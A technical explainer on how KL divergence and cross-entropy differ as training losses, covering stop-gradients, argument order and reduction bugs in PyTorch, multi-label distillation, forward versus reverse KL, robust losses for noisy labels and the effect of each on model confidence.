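Training moves against the gradient, so the two losses push the target in opposite directions. KL lowers the target's dog logit, which brings the target closer to the output. Cross-entropy raises it, although the target already gives "dog" more probability than the output does. Even when the two distributions are equal, cross-entropy keeps sharpening the target. Because cross-entropy is linear in t, the target that minimizes it for any q is the hard label for q's top class. If both the target and the output can change, cross-entropy approaches zero only as both approach the same hard label.

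This difference matters in semi-supervised learning, where a network also trains on images without labels. A common method gives the network a lightly altered and a heavily altered version of the same image and penalises the KL divergence between the two outputs. If the loss is cross-entropy instead and gradients flow through the target, the network can lower the loss on an unlabelled image by becoming more confident in the class it already predicts, even if that class is wrong. KL divergence does not add this pressure, but it is zero whenever the two outputs match, even if the network gives the same output for every image, so the method still needs labelled examples.

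### Stopping the gradient

Developers usually avoid the problem with a stop-gradient (`detach` in PyTorch), which treats the target as a constant when computing gradients. Cross-entropy and KL divergence then have identical gradients again.

The target is constant only within a single training step, because the next step recomputes it from the updated weights. H(t) can therefore change during training, so a falling cross-entropy may mean only that the target has become more confident. This makes KL the better number to monitor.

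Detaching the model's output q instead means that only the target receives gradients, and this is where the choice of loss matters most. Minimizing KL moves the target towards q, while minimizing cross-entropy moves it towards a hard label.

Some targets contain the student's own output. In *DemoPSD* (2026), a language model learns from a blend of its own distribution and that of a teacher with access to a reference answer. The student's share of the blend, α, grows where the two distributions differ more. The loss is reverse KL, with a stop-gradient around the whole target, including α and the normalizing constant. The gradient then keeps the usual reverse-KL form, with the teacher's signal scaled by 1 − α. Without the stop-gradient, the student could also lower the loss by changing its own target.

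Cross-entropy is never a safe substitute for reverse KL, even if the teacher is frozen. H(q, t) equals KL(q || t) plus H(q), the entropy of the model's own output, which changes during training.

### Adversarial training and decoupled KL

Adversarial training can deliberately pass gradients through both distributions. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier predict a different class. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) splits a classifier's error under such changes into its ordinary error and a boundary error, which counts correctly classified inputs that lie too close to another class. The paper's method, TRADES, minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the difference between the outputs for the clean and perturbed inputs.

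A toy example in the paper shows how the penalty can reduce accuracy. The inputs lie on a line, and the true class alternates in strips so narrow that a small change always reaches the next strip. The perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can fool it on every input. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. As the weight on the penalty grows, TRADES moves from the perfect classifier to the constant one, which has zero penalty because its output never changes.

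For several classes, the penalty is usually a KL divergence. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, writes it as KL(clean || perturbed), with a weight of 6 on CIFAR-10. The same network produces both outputs. If t in the table above is the clean output and q the perturbed one, the penalty raises the perturbed dog probability and lowers the clean one until they meet. Replacing KL with cross-entropy would add six times the entropy of the clean output to the loss, which would push the clean predictions towards full confidence.

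Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, analysed the gradients on the two sides separately. They proved that KL has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses:

¼ Σ_j Σ_k t_j t_k · [(v_j − v_k) − (z_j − z_k)]² − Σ_k t_k log q_k

In the first term, gradients flow only through the target's logits v, and the weights t_j t_k are held constant. This term pushes the gaps between the target's logits toward the gaps between the model's logits. The second term is ordinary cross-entropy with a detached target. The equivalence holds for the gradients but not for the value of the loss.

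A stop-gradient on the target makes the first term of the formula a constant, so ordinary distillation uses only the cross-entropy. Cui and colleagues consider this a weakness and let the first term act on the student's logits as well. That term is zero when the student matches the teacher, so if the student can match its teacher, the term changes the path of training but not the optimum.

They tested the changes one at a time, in distillation on ImageNet and in adversarial training on CIFAR-100:

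| Loss | Distilled student's accuracy | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 71.03% | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled KL, same gradients | 71.03% | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| First term acts on both sides | 71.60% | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Also with smoother weights, averaged by class | 71.91% | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The second row confirms the equivalence, apart from small differences between runs. In distillation, most of the gain came from restoring the gradient that the stop-gradient had removed. In adversarial training, where the first term was already active on the clean side, nearly all of the gain came from the new weights. The loss is a revision of the group's earlier Improved KL loss, and the two perform almost equally on ImageNet. One student reached 71.91% accuracy with both, and another reached 72.84% with the old version and 72.92% with the new one.

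### Argument order

A correct formula can still be coded incorrectly. PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* takes the model's output first and the target second, the opposite of the order in KL(t || q). The output must be log-probabilities, and the target must be probabilities unless `log_target` is set. MindSpore and the generalised KL loss in Optax, a JAX library, use the same argument order.

The dog picture makes a convenient test, since the correct forward KL is 0.085:

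| Call | Value returned |
|---|---|
| Log q first, t second, reduction "batchmean" | 0.085 |
| Log t first, q second, reduction "batchmean" | 0.092 |
| Plain q first, t second, reduction "batchmean" | −1.232 |
| Log q first, t second, default reduction "mean" | 0.028 |

Swapping the arguments of KL divergence produces reverse KL, and the mistake causes neither an error message nor an implausible value. Published formulas are also an unreliable guide to the order. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the TRADES penalty as KL(perturbed || clean), the reverse of the form in *SORA*. In *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023) put the student first in their formula for standard distillation and the teacher first in a later one.

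Passing probabilities where the function expects log-probabilities is a worse mistake. The part of the loss that depends on the model becomes −Σ t_k q_k, which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the target's top class, so the model learns a hard label from a soft target. Its accuracy may look normal, but its confidence will rise past 0.7. A negative loss is a sign of this mistake, because a correctly computed KL divergence between two probability distributions cannot be negative.

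### Scaling errors

PyTorch's default reduction, "mean", divides the summed loss by both the number of examples and the number of classes, K. "Batchmean" divides only by the number of examples, which gives the true KL divergence. According to the PyTorch 1.10 documentation, "mean" would behave like "batchmean" from the next major release. Version 2 did not include this change, and the current documentation for *KLDivLoss* and *torch.nn.functional.kl_div* still lists "mean" as the default. The *KLDivLoss* page includes a warning that "mean" does not return the true divergence.

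A language model's output has one dimension for texts, one for positions in the text and one for the vocabulary, but "batchmean" divides the summed loss by the size of the first dimension only. With 8 texts of 500 tokens each, the result is 500 times the average per token. Merging texts and positions into a single dimension before the call gives the average per token.

A constant factor does little harm when KL is the only loss. With plain gradient descent it acts like a change of learning rate, and optimisers such as Adam largely cancel it because they rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients. It does more harm when the loss also has a hard-label term, because it then changes the balance between the two terms.

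Leaving out the T² factor also weakens the soft-target term, because softening both outputs shrinks the gradient by a factor of about T². With K = 100 and T = 4, the two errors together shrink the term by a factor of about 100 × 16 = 1,600. The table shows what remains of it for intended weights of 0.3 on the hard label and 0.7 on the soft target. *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* uses these weights and specifies "batchmean".

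| Reduction | T² factor | Size of soft-target term | Its share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| batchmean | yes | as intended | 70% |
| batchmean | no | 1/16 | 12.7% |
| mean | yes | 1/100 | 2.3% |
| mean | no | 1/1,600 | 0.15% |

In the last row, the student learns almost entirely from hard labels. A developer who saw no benefit from the teacher could easily blame distillation instead of the code.

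Mishra and colleagues deliberately divided the KL term by K. On CIFAR-100, the student became better calibrated but less accurate. Their teacher was overconfident, so part of the calibration gain may come from giving the teacher less weight. They recovered the accuracy by adding mixup and similar image augmentations. Anyone comparing distillation results across papers has to check the reduction, since the same stated weights can produce very different losses.

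### Independent yes/no classes

Softmax assumes that exactly one class is correct, but a street photograph may contain a bus, a car and a person at once. Models for such multi-label tasks usually make a separate yes/no prediction for each class by applying the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k)), to each logit z_k. The resulting probabilities need not sum to 1.

The proof that KL divergence is never negative depends on both distributions having the same sum. Without that, it shows only that Σ t_k log(t_k / q_k) is at least Σ t_k − Σ q_k, which is negative whenever the student's values have the larger sum. In this example, the student is too high on every label:

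| Label | Teacher t | Student q | t log(t/q) | Two-way KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.049 | 0.021 |
| Car | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.094 | 0.044 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.110 | 0.116 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.15 | −0.253 | 0.181 |

A perfect copy of the teacher would have a loss of 0, which is worse than −0.253. The loss falls further as the student's values rise, and reaches its minimum of −0.504 when the student assigns every label a probability of 1.

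Converting the outputs with softmax removes the negative values but distorts the target. The teacher's logits here are 2.20, 1.39 and −2.20, and softmax turns them into 69% bus, 31% car and under 1% dog, as if the photograph could show only one of them. Lowering all three logits by 10 would leave these percentages unchanged, although the teacher's sigmoid probability for each object would then be close to zero. *Knowledge Distillation from Single to Multi Labels* (2023) gives the mutual exclusivity of softmax probabilities as the reason for using the sigmoid.

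Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Label Knowledge Distillation*, instead treat each label as its own two-class problem and add up the divergences:

Σ_k KL([t_k, 1 − t_k] || [q_k, 1 − q_k])

The yes and no probabilities for each class sum to 1, so no class's KL term can be negative, and the "no" part adds the missing penalty for setting q_k too high. The gradient on each logit is q_k − t_k, as with softmax. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) shows that the sum of these terms equals binary cross-entropy for hard yes/no labels. For fixed soft targets, the sum and binary cross-entropy differ only by a constant.

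The generalised KL divergence, which Optax provides for values that do not sum to 1, adds Σ q_k − Σ t_k to the usual formula. It is 0.097 in the example, and it is zero only when the student matches the teacher. But its gradient with respect to a sigmoid logit is (1 − q_k)(q_k − t_k), which is close to zero when the student wrongly gives a class a probability near 1. If the student gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the gradient is 0.009, compared with 0.89 for the two-way KL.

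In PyTorch, `BCEWithLogitsLoss` computes the binary cross-entropy directly from logits and accepts soft targets. Its default reduction also averages over the classes, so the loss is again divided by K unless the developer sums over the classes instead.

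## Forward and reverse KL compared

For a classifier with one soft target per input, forward KL, KL(t || q), and reverse KL, KL(q || t), have the same minimum. The terms papers usually use to distinguish them, "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, are therefore misleading in this setting. A mode is a peak of a distribution.

### The shared minimum

In either direction, KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so q = t is the best output under both if the model can produce it. Reverse KL also has no other minimum, because it is the sum of Σ q_k log q_k, which is strictly convex in q, and −Σ q_k log t_k, which is linear. *SelecTKD* (2025), a paper on distilling language models, uses this convexity to show that the minimum is unique.

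Singh and colleagues reject reverse KL for annotators' votes because they mistakenly place its minimum for the target t = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at the hard label (1, 0, 0). Reverse KL is log(1/0.6) = 0.511 there and 0 at q = t. Their claim would be true of the reverse cross-entropy, H(q, t) = −Σ q_k log t_k, which is linear in q and therefore lowest when all the probability is on the target's top class. But reverse KL is H(q, t) − H(q), so it also rewards the model for spreading its probability. At (1, 0, 0) the cross-entropy is 0.511 and the entropy is 0, while at q = t both are 0.898 and cancel. The error does not affect the paper's experiments, which train with soft-label cross-entropy and so use forward KL.

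The gradient confirms the result for the logits. A change in z_k changes every probability, at the rate ∂q_j/∂z_k = q_j([j = k] − q_k), and the derivative of reverse KL with respect to q_j is log(q_j / t_j) + 1. Multiplying the two and summing over j cancels the 1s and leaves

∂KL(q || t)/∂z_k = q_k · [log(q_k / t_k) − KL(q || t)]

Softmax never outputs 0, so this is 0 for every class only if log(q_k / t_k) is the same for all of them. Since both distributions sum to 1, that shared value must be 0, and q = t.

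Earlier papers recommended reverse KL for language models, arguing that it concentrates on the teacher's main peaks and ignores the long tail of unlikely words. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) object in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* that this behaviour depends on the student's distribution having a single peak, like a Gaussian, and on both distributions being continuous. A softmax over a vocabulary satisfies neither assumption. In their toy runs, a student trained with either direction of KL matched the teacher's distribution after 200 epochs, whatever its shape.

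Near the optimum, forward and reverse KL also have nearly the same gradient, so training follows nearly the same path. When q is close to t, log(q_k / t_k) is approximately (q_k − t_k)/t_k and the KL term in the brackets is negligible, so the reverse gradient is approximately q_k − t_k, the gradient of forward KL. For the dog picture with t = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and an output of (0.68, 0.21, 0.11), the forward gradient is (−0.020, 0.010, 0.010) and the reverse gradient is (−0.0204, 0.0100, 0.0104).

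"Close" has a strict meaning here. Zucchet and Linderman point out that the log-ratio must be small for every class, and a small KL divergence does not guarantee this. Take t = (0.9899, 0.01, 0.0001) and q = (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). The forward KL is only 0.023, but the two gradients differ greatly on the third class:

| Class | t | q | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9899 | 0.96 | −0.030 | −0.116 |
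| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.104 |

The model's probability is twice the target's for the second class and 200 times the target's for the third. The gradient of forward KL depends on the difference between the two probabilities, so it is only twice as large for the third class as for the second. The gradient of reverse KL depends on their ratio, and it is almost nine times as large for the third class as for the second. In a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, most classes have probabilities this small.

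### One answer for several targets

A model must sometimes fit several different targets with one output distribution, either because several teachers or annotators supplied targets for the same image or because the network cannot tell two inputs apart. No output matches every target, and forward and reverse KL lead to different compromises.

Under forward KL, as derived earlier, the best output is the arithmetic mean of the targets. For reverse KL, the average loss over n targets is

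(1/n) Σ_i KL(q || t⁽ⁱ⁾) = Σ_k q_k log q_k − Σ_k q_k · (1/n) Σ_i log t_k⁽ⁱ⁾

The average of the logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, m_k = (t_k⁽¹⁾ · … · t_k⁽ⁿ⁾)^(1/n). The numbers m_k usually sum to less than 1, so let Z be their sum and g_k = m_k / Z. Then

(1/n) Σ_i KL(q || t⁽ⁱ⁾) = KL(q || g) − log Z

The last term does not depend on the model, so the minimum lies at q = g, the normalised geometric mean. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025), a paper on making generated text more consistent, gives this proof but calls KL(q || t) the "forward" direction.

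Statisticians use both answers to combine expert opinions. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* shows that the linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities, is optimal for one direction of the divergence, and the log-linear pool, which averages their log-probabilities and normalises the result, is optimal for the other. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) covers experts with unequal weights. When the targets are softmax outputs, the log-linear pool is the softmax of their averaged logits. A student that learns from several teachers therefore averages their probabilities under forward KL and their logits under reverse KL.

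Three pairs of targets show how far the answers can diverge:

| Example | First target | Second target | Best output, forward KL | Best output, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) | (0.6, 0.01, 0.39) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.828, 0.086, 0.086) |
| B | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) | (0.447, 0.447, 0.105) |
| C | (0.69, 0.01, 0.3) | (0.01, 0.69, 0.3) | (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) | (0.178, 0.178, 0.644) |

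In example A, the slogans seem to hold. Forward KL gives each of the two minor classes 0.2, while reverse KL gives the first class 0.83, more than either target does. One target gives the second class 0.39 and the other gives it 0.01. The arithmetic mean of these values is 0.2, but the geometric mean is 0.062 because a single near-zero value pulls a product down. The first class has the same arithmetic and geometric mean because the targets agree on it.

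In example B, reverse KL covers both peaks equally, although a mode-seeking loss should settle on one of them. It is also less confident than forward KL, giving each peak 44.7% rather than 47.5%, and it gives the third class about twice as much probability as either target does. The geometric mean reduces each of the two peak classes from 0.475 to 0.212 but leaves the third at 0.05, so normalising raises the third class's probability. In example C, this effect determines the prediction, with reverse KL giving 64% to a class that neither target ranks first.

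Reverse KL favours classes that no target gives a very low probability, whether or not those classes are peaks. It can produce a hard label when the targets share only one class. For the targets (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4), the best output is (1, 0, 0), with an average loss of 0.511. The term "mode-covering" describes forward KL more accurately than "mode-seeking" describes reverse KL. The best output under forward KL is the arithmetic mean of the targets, so with n targets each class gets at least 1/n of the probability that any one target gives it.

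Averaging the targets before training removes the difference, because forward and reverse KL then have their minimum at the same distribution. Adding the two losses without averaging the targets gives a compromise, which is about (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) for example A. *Curved representational Bregman divergences and their applications* (2025) characterises this compromise exactly.

### When reverse KL does pick one peak

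The slogans come from approximate inference, which replaces a complicated distribution with a simple one. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) fits a single Gaussian to a mixture of two, one tall and narrow, the other short and wide. No single Gaussian has two peaks, so the fit cannot be exact. At the exclusive end of Minka's range of divergences, beyond reverse KL, the best Gaussian covers only the component with the larger total probability, which need not be the taller one. At the other end, it stretches across both.

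Minka also gives a discrete example. Two yes/no variables always have the same value, "no" with probability 1/4 and "yes" with probability 3/4, and the approximation must treat them as independent. If it leaves either variable uncertain, it gives some probability to unequal values, which never occur, so reverse KL is infinite. Reverse KL is finite only if the approximation is certain of "both yes", which gives log(4/3) = 0.288, or certain of "both no", which gives log 4 = 1.386. Its minimum is therefore at "both yes". Forward KL is lowest when each variable has the correct probability of "yes", 3/4, which puts 3/8 of the probability on unequal values.

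Mode-seeking therefore depends on the model being unable to represent the target, not on continuity, the second assumption that Wu and colleagues name. Minka concluded that none of the approximations "is inherently superior", since the choice depends on which properties of the target one wants to keep.

*CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fast video generation, considers a teacher that is a mixture of non-overlapping components with weights π_j and a student that can reproduce only one of them. If the student reproduces component j, the reverse KL is −log π_j plus any error in fitting that component. With weights 0.6 and 0.4, perfect fits give 0.511 and 0.916, so the heavier component gives the lower reverse KL unless its fitting error is larger by more than 0.405. Similarly, if a classifier could output only hard labels, its best output under reverse KL for the target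 (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would be (1, 0, 0). A softmax classifier has no such restriction on a single input.

It may be restricted across inputs, because the same weights serve all of them. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, accept that the two directions share an optimum but note that the argument assumes a student with enough capacity to match the teacher, trained all the way to the optimum. A small student of a large language model rarely has that. They split reverse KL into a part for the top class, m, and a part for the rest:

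KL(q || t) = KL([q_m, 1 − q_m] || [t_m, 1 − t_m]) + (1 − q_m) · KL(q̂ || t̂)

Here q̂ and t̂ are the distributions over the other classes, each rescaled to sum to 1. The factor 1 − q_m depends on the model, so a student can reduce the second part by raising its top probability without correcting its errors among the other classes.

Suppose the target for the dog picture is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the model outputs (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The dog probability is already correct, so forward KL has zero gradient on the dog logit. The reverse KL gradient is 0.7 × (0 − 0.069) = −0.049, so training raises the dog logit. If the model can correct the cat and deer probabilities, the rise is temporary. If it must always give deer twice the probability of cat, reverse KL settles at a dog probability of 0.746, while forward KL stays at 0.7. This happens because reverse KL weights the error among the other classes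 by 1 − q_m, which shrinks as the dog probability rises. In forward KL, the weight is 1 − t_m, which is fixed. Luong and colleagues propose replacing 1 − q_m with a constant, which removes the push on the top logit.

Disagreement about the minor classes raised the model's confidence in this example and in example A, while disagreement about the top class lowered it in example B. A toy model by Zucchet and Linderman shows that the effect can also change sign in a network with shared weights. Its inputs are fixed random vectors, and a single weight matrix followed by a softmax maps each vector to probabilities over 64 words. With few inputs, the student can match every target, and the direction of the KL makes no difference. With more inputs, reverse KL usually gave the student a lower entropy than the teacher, but it gave a higher entropy past a certain number of inputs or when the teacher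 spread its probability widely.

The split into H(q, t) − H(q) explains the reversal. Minimising the first term pulls probability towards the target's most likely classes, while minimising the second spreads it out. If the target is nearly flat, the first term hardly varies with q, so the second dominates. Conflicting targets can have a similar effect. In example B, both disputed classes have the same average log-probability, so moving probability between them doesn't change the first term.

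### Confident errors

The gradients also differ when a model with enough capacity starts far from its target. Each component of the reverse gradient contains the factor q_k, the model's probability for class k, so the correction is tiny when the model gives almost no probability to the class it should predict. For the target t = (0.9, 0.1), the table lists the losses and the gradients on the first logit as the model becomes more confident in the wrong class.

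| q | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.037 | 0.044 | −0.100 | −0.130 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.368 | 0.511 | −0.400 | −0.549 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 1.758 | 1.758 | −0.800 | −0.396 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | 3.821 | 2.225 | −0.890 | −0.067 |
| (0.001, 0.999) | 5.892 | 2.292 | −0.899 | −0.009 |

For moderate errors, reverse KL gives a stronger correction than forward KL. Its gradient is largest in magnitude, about −0.64, when the first class's probability q_1 is about 0.33. It then shrinks as q_1 falls, and in the table's last row it is about a hundredth of the forward gradient. Forward KL grows without limit as q_1 approaches 0, but reverse KL levels off and never exceeds log(1/0.1) = 2.303, its value when the model is certain of the class the target favours least. Because it is bounded, reverse KL is not convex in the logits, unlike forward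 KL, although it is convex in q. Its only stationary point at finite logits is still q = t, but training can spend a long time on the plateau before reaching it.

An input on which the student is confidently wrong has about a hundred times less influence on the update under reverse KL than under forward KL. A larger learning rate does not solve this, because it scales the gradients of all the examples in a batch equally, so the moderate errors still determine the direction of the update. The problem is smaller for a network that starts from random weights, since its first outputs are usually spread over the classes. A pretrained student may already be confident in the wrong class when distillation begins.

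When the model gives a class far more probability than the target does, the reverse gradient can be much larger than the forward gradient. Every component of the forward gradient lies between −1 and 1, but the reverse gradient contains log(q_k / t_k), which grows without limit as t_k approaches 0. If the target gives a class a probability of one in a billion and a two-class model gives it 0.1, the forward gradient on that class's logit is 0.1 and the reverse gradient is 1.67. Luong and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum of the two losses is hard to control, because the reverse term can dominate it whatever the weights.

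This also makes reverse KL sensitive to a teacher's very low logits, which may be mostly noise. Forward KL at T = 1 barely changes when the teacher's probability for a class drops from one in a million to one in a billion. In reverse KL, the same drop adds log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the log-ratio, which raises the loss substantially if the student gives the class noticeable probability.

*ToDi* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues) describes forward KL as raising the probability of words that the student underestimates, and reverse KL as lowering the probability of words that it overestimates. The signs of the logit gradients match this description only roughly, and both losses do some of each, but it fits the extremes in the examples above. *ABKD* frames distillation as a balance between concentrating on classes with large errors and on classes in which the student is already confident. The factor q_k in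 the reverse gradient concentrates training on the confident classes.

Researchers disagree about which classes reverse KL fits first. Wu and colleagues found in toy experiments that forward KL fitted the head of the distribution, its most likely classes, in the early epochs, while reverse KL fitted the tail. Luong and colleagues describe reverse KL as concentrating on the dominant classes. Adaptive KL, the method Wu and colleagues propose, combines the two losses. It defines the head as the top classes that together hold at least half of the teacher's probability, and it weights forward KL by the head's share of the total gap between teacher and student.

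Both descriptions can be right at different points in training. While the student still gives unlikely classes too much probability, their log-ratio is large and reverse KL lowers their probabilities quickly. After that, the factor q_k in their gradient is close to zero, so nearly all the remaining gradient falls on the likely classes. The relative order of the unlikely classes may therefore stay wrong for a long time.

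Luong and colleagues argue that this makes reverse KL faster when there are many classes. They fitted a free vector of logits to a fixed, heavy-tailed target. With 1,000 classes, the two directions reached similar solutions within 300 epochs, but with 50,000, reverse KL was much closer to the target by then. They suggest, but do not prove, that the smaller number of active classes explains the result. The experiment fitted free logits to a single target, without the shared weights of a real student.

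### Reverse KL with hard labels

With a hard label, each wrong class contributes q_k log(q_k / 0) to reverse KL. Softmax gives every class some probability, so the loss is infinite for every output the model can produce, good or bad. A soft target with even one zero, which is common with mixup and small groups of annotators, has the same effect. Forward KL avoids this problem because a class with t_k = 0 adds nothing to it. This is a sounder reason to prefer forward KL on votes than the one Singh and colleagues give.

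Replacing zeros in the target with a small number makes reverse KL finite, but its value then depends on the number chosen. With votes of (0.7, 0.3, 0) and an output of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the third class adds 0.46 to the reverse KL if the zero is replaced with 0.001, and 1.61 if it is replaced with 0.00000001. The total forward KL is 0.108.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, turned this workaround into a method for data with many wrong labels. They took the reverse cross-entropy, H(q, t), and set log 0 to a negative constant A. With a hard label y, the correct class contributes nothing because log 1 = 0, and each wrong class contributes −A · q_k, so the loss is

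−A · (1 − q_y)

This loss is reverse cross-entropy, which lacks reverse KL's entropy term and so has a different optimum. Clipped reverse cross-entropy decreases until q_y = 1, whereas clipped reverse KL reaches its minimum at finite logits, where q_y = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^A). For ten classes and A = −4, this is 0.858. Clipping reverse KL therefore amounts to training on a smoothed label.

The gradient of the clipped cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit is A · q_y(1 − q_y), which again shrinks toward zero when the model is confident in another class. With A = −4, the gradient is −1 at q_y = 0.5, where it is strongest, and −0.004 at q_y = 0.001. Ordinary cross-entropy has gradients of −0.5 and −0.999 at the same points. The shrinking gradient is a weakness when the teacher is reliable, but it helps when labels are unreliable, because a label to which a confident model assigns low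 probability is more likely to be wrong.

Wang and colleagues proved that random label errors do not move the minimum of this loss. For any output, the losses for the K possible labels add up to the constant −A(K − 1). If a share η of the labels changes to a random wrong class, the expected loss is therefore

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · (loss with the correct label) − Aη

The same classifier minimises the loss with and without the errors as long as the factor in front is positive, which requires η < 1 − 1/K. For ten classes, this allows any error rate below 90%. If the errors favour particular classes, the result needs stronger conditions, including that some classifier reaches zero loss on the correct labels.

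The result describes the minimum of the loss and does not guarantee that training finds it. Because the reverse term's gradient is weak far from the label, Wang and colleagues keep ordinary cross-entropy in the loss, with its own weight. They tested the sum on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels changed at random. With cross-entropy alone, an eight-layer network had an accuracy of about 60% on the hardest class and above 90% on the easiest classes. With the reverse term added, class accuracies ranged from 75% to 95%. The network trained with cross-entropy alone had an average confidence of about 0.5 on correctly labelled images of the hardest class, and the reverse term's gradient is strongest at that confidence.

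*NLKI* (2025) applies the same loss to small models that answer questions about images, on datasets with 10% to 30% wrong labels. It sets A = −4 and weights the cross-entropy by 0.1 and the reverse term by 1. At q_y = 0.5, the gradient on the labelled class is −1.05, nearly all from the reverse term. At q_y = 0.001, it is −0.104, nearly all from the cross-entropy, so the model does not ignore the example completely.

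The clipped loss is robust to wrong labels, but it also discards legitimate disagreement among annotators. If the votes for the dog picture arrive one at a time as hard labels, the expected value of the clipped loss is −A · (1 − 0.7q_1 − 0.2q_2 − 0.1q_3). This is lowest when the model gives "dog" a probability of 1, whereas ordinary cross-entropy on the same votes is lowest at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The clipped loss therefore suits data in which the three dissenting votes are mistakes.

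## How the direction affects confidence in trained models

When a model cannot match all its targets, forward and reverse KL can leave it with very different confidence, as the examples above show. Zucchet and Linderman proved that a student trained to convergence with forward KL is less confident on average than its teacher, with an average entropy higher by exactly the remaining KL divergence.

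### The entropy identity

The last layer of a classifier computes the logits as a linear function of the network's features. Multiplying its weights and biases by 1 + ε therefore multiplies every logit on every input by 1 + ε. For one input, the cross-entropy becomes

−(1 + ε) Σ_k t_k z_k + log Σ_j exp((1 + ε) z_j)

and its rate of change at ε = 0 is

Σ_k q_k z_k − Σ_k t_k z_k

This is the average logit under the model's output minus the average logit under the target. At a stationary point of training, small changes in the weights don't affect the loss to first order, so the difference averages to zero over the training inputs.

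The entropy of the output is its cross-entropy with itself, so it has the same form with q in place of t:

H(q) = −Σ_k q_k z_k + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The entropy and the cross-entropy differ only in the average logit, so at a stationary point their averages over the training inputs are equal. Splitting the cross-entropy into H(t) and KL(t || q) gives the identity:

average H(q) = average H(t) + average KL(t || q)

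Two pairs of targets from the comparison of forward and reverse KL illustrate how the direction affects confidence. In each pair, the model must give the same output for both targets.

| Targets | Average entropy of the targets | Entropy of the best output, forward KL | Entropy of the best output, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.6, 0.01, 0.39) | 0.720 | 0.950 | 0.579 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | 0.394 | 0.857 | 0.957 |

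In the first row, the remaining forward KL is 0.950 − 0.720 = 0.230. Reverse KL gives a lower entropy than the targets in the first row, but in the second row it gives an even higher entropy than forward KL does.

The identity holds for the average over inputs, but on a single input the student can be more confident than its teacher, as Nagarajan and colleagues observed in language tasks. Zucchet and Linderman show that the identity holds for each input if the network can also rescale each input's logits, for example with a learned, input-dependent temperature.

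### Conditions, and what they imply for temperature

The identity holds for any source of targets, including hard labels, annotators' votes and teacher outputs. It requires that training has converged, at least in the scale of the logits, and that the averages are taken over the training data, weighted as in the loss. With hard labels on separable data, the loss has no stationary point at finite weights, and the entropy and the loss both approach zero.

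A penalty on large weights breaks the equality. If the loss includes (c/2) · ‖W‖², where W is the last layer's weight matrix, the same calculation shows that the average entropy exceeds the average cross-entropy by c · ‖W‖², so the model is even less confident on its training data. If the loss softens both models' outputs with a temperature T, the equality holds for the softened outputs but not necessarily at T = 1, where the student is used.

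The identity also means that T = 1 is the best temperature on the training set. Dividing the logits by T is the same as multiplying them by 1/T, and the loss is convex in 1/T, so a zero derivative at T = 1 marks the minimum. Temperature scaling therefore needs held-out data, because fitting it to the training data would leave the model unchanged, however overconfident it is on new data.

On new data, a network's average cross-entropy and average entropy can differ. At T = 1, the average loss changes with 1/T at a rate equal to the average cross-entropy minus the average entropy. If a network has an average entropy of 0.2 on held-out data and an average cross-entropy of 1.0, raising the temperature lowers the loss, so the network is overconfident. If the entropy is larger, lowering the temperature reduces the loss. Equal averages do not prove good calibration, because overconfidence on some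 inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

### Reverse KL has no such identity

The same scaling argument applied to reverse KL gives a different condition. When the logits grow by a factor of 1 + ε, reverse KL changes at the rate

Var_q(log q) − Cov_q(log q, log t)

where the variance and covariance weight the classes by the model's own output. At a stationary point this averages to zero. From it, Zucchet and Linderman derive that the student's log-probabilities vary no more, on average, than the teacher's do under the same weights. This does not determine the entropy. The variance of log q is zero for a uniform output and close to zero for an output that is almost a hard label, so the condition cannot tell the most uncertain student from the most confident one.

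In their toy model, reverse KL lowered the student's entropy on easier tasks and raised it on harder ones. By default, the student trained on 2,048 inputs, each a vector of 128 numbers, for 40,000 steps. They varied the number of inputs from 192 to 67,584 and the teacher's perplexity, the effective number of words among which it spreads its probability, from 1 to 32. Forward KL raised the student's entropy above the teacher's throughout.

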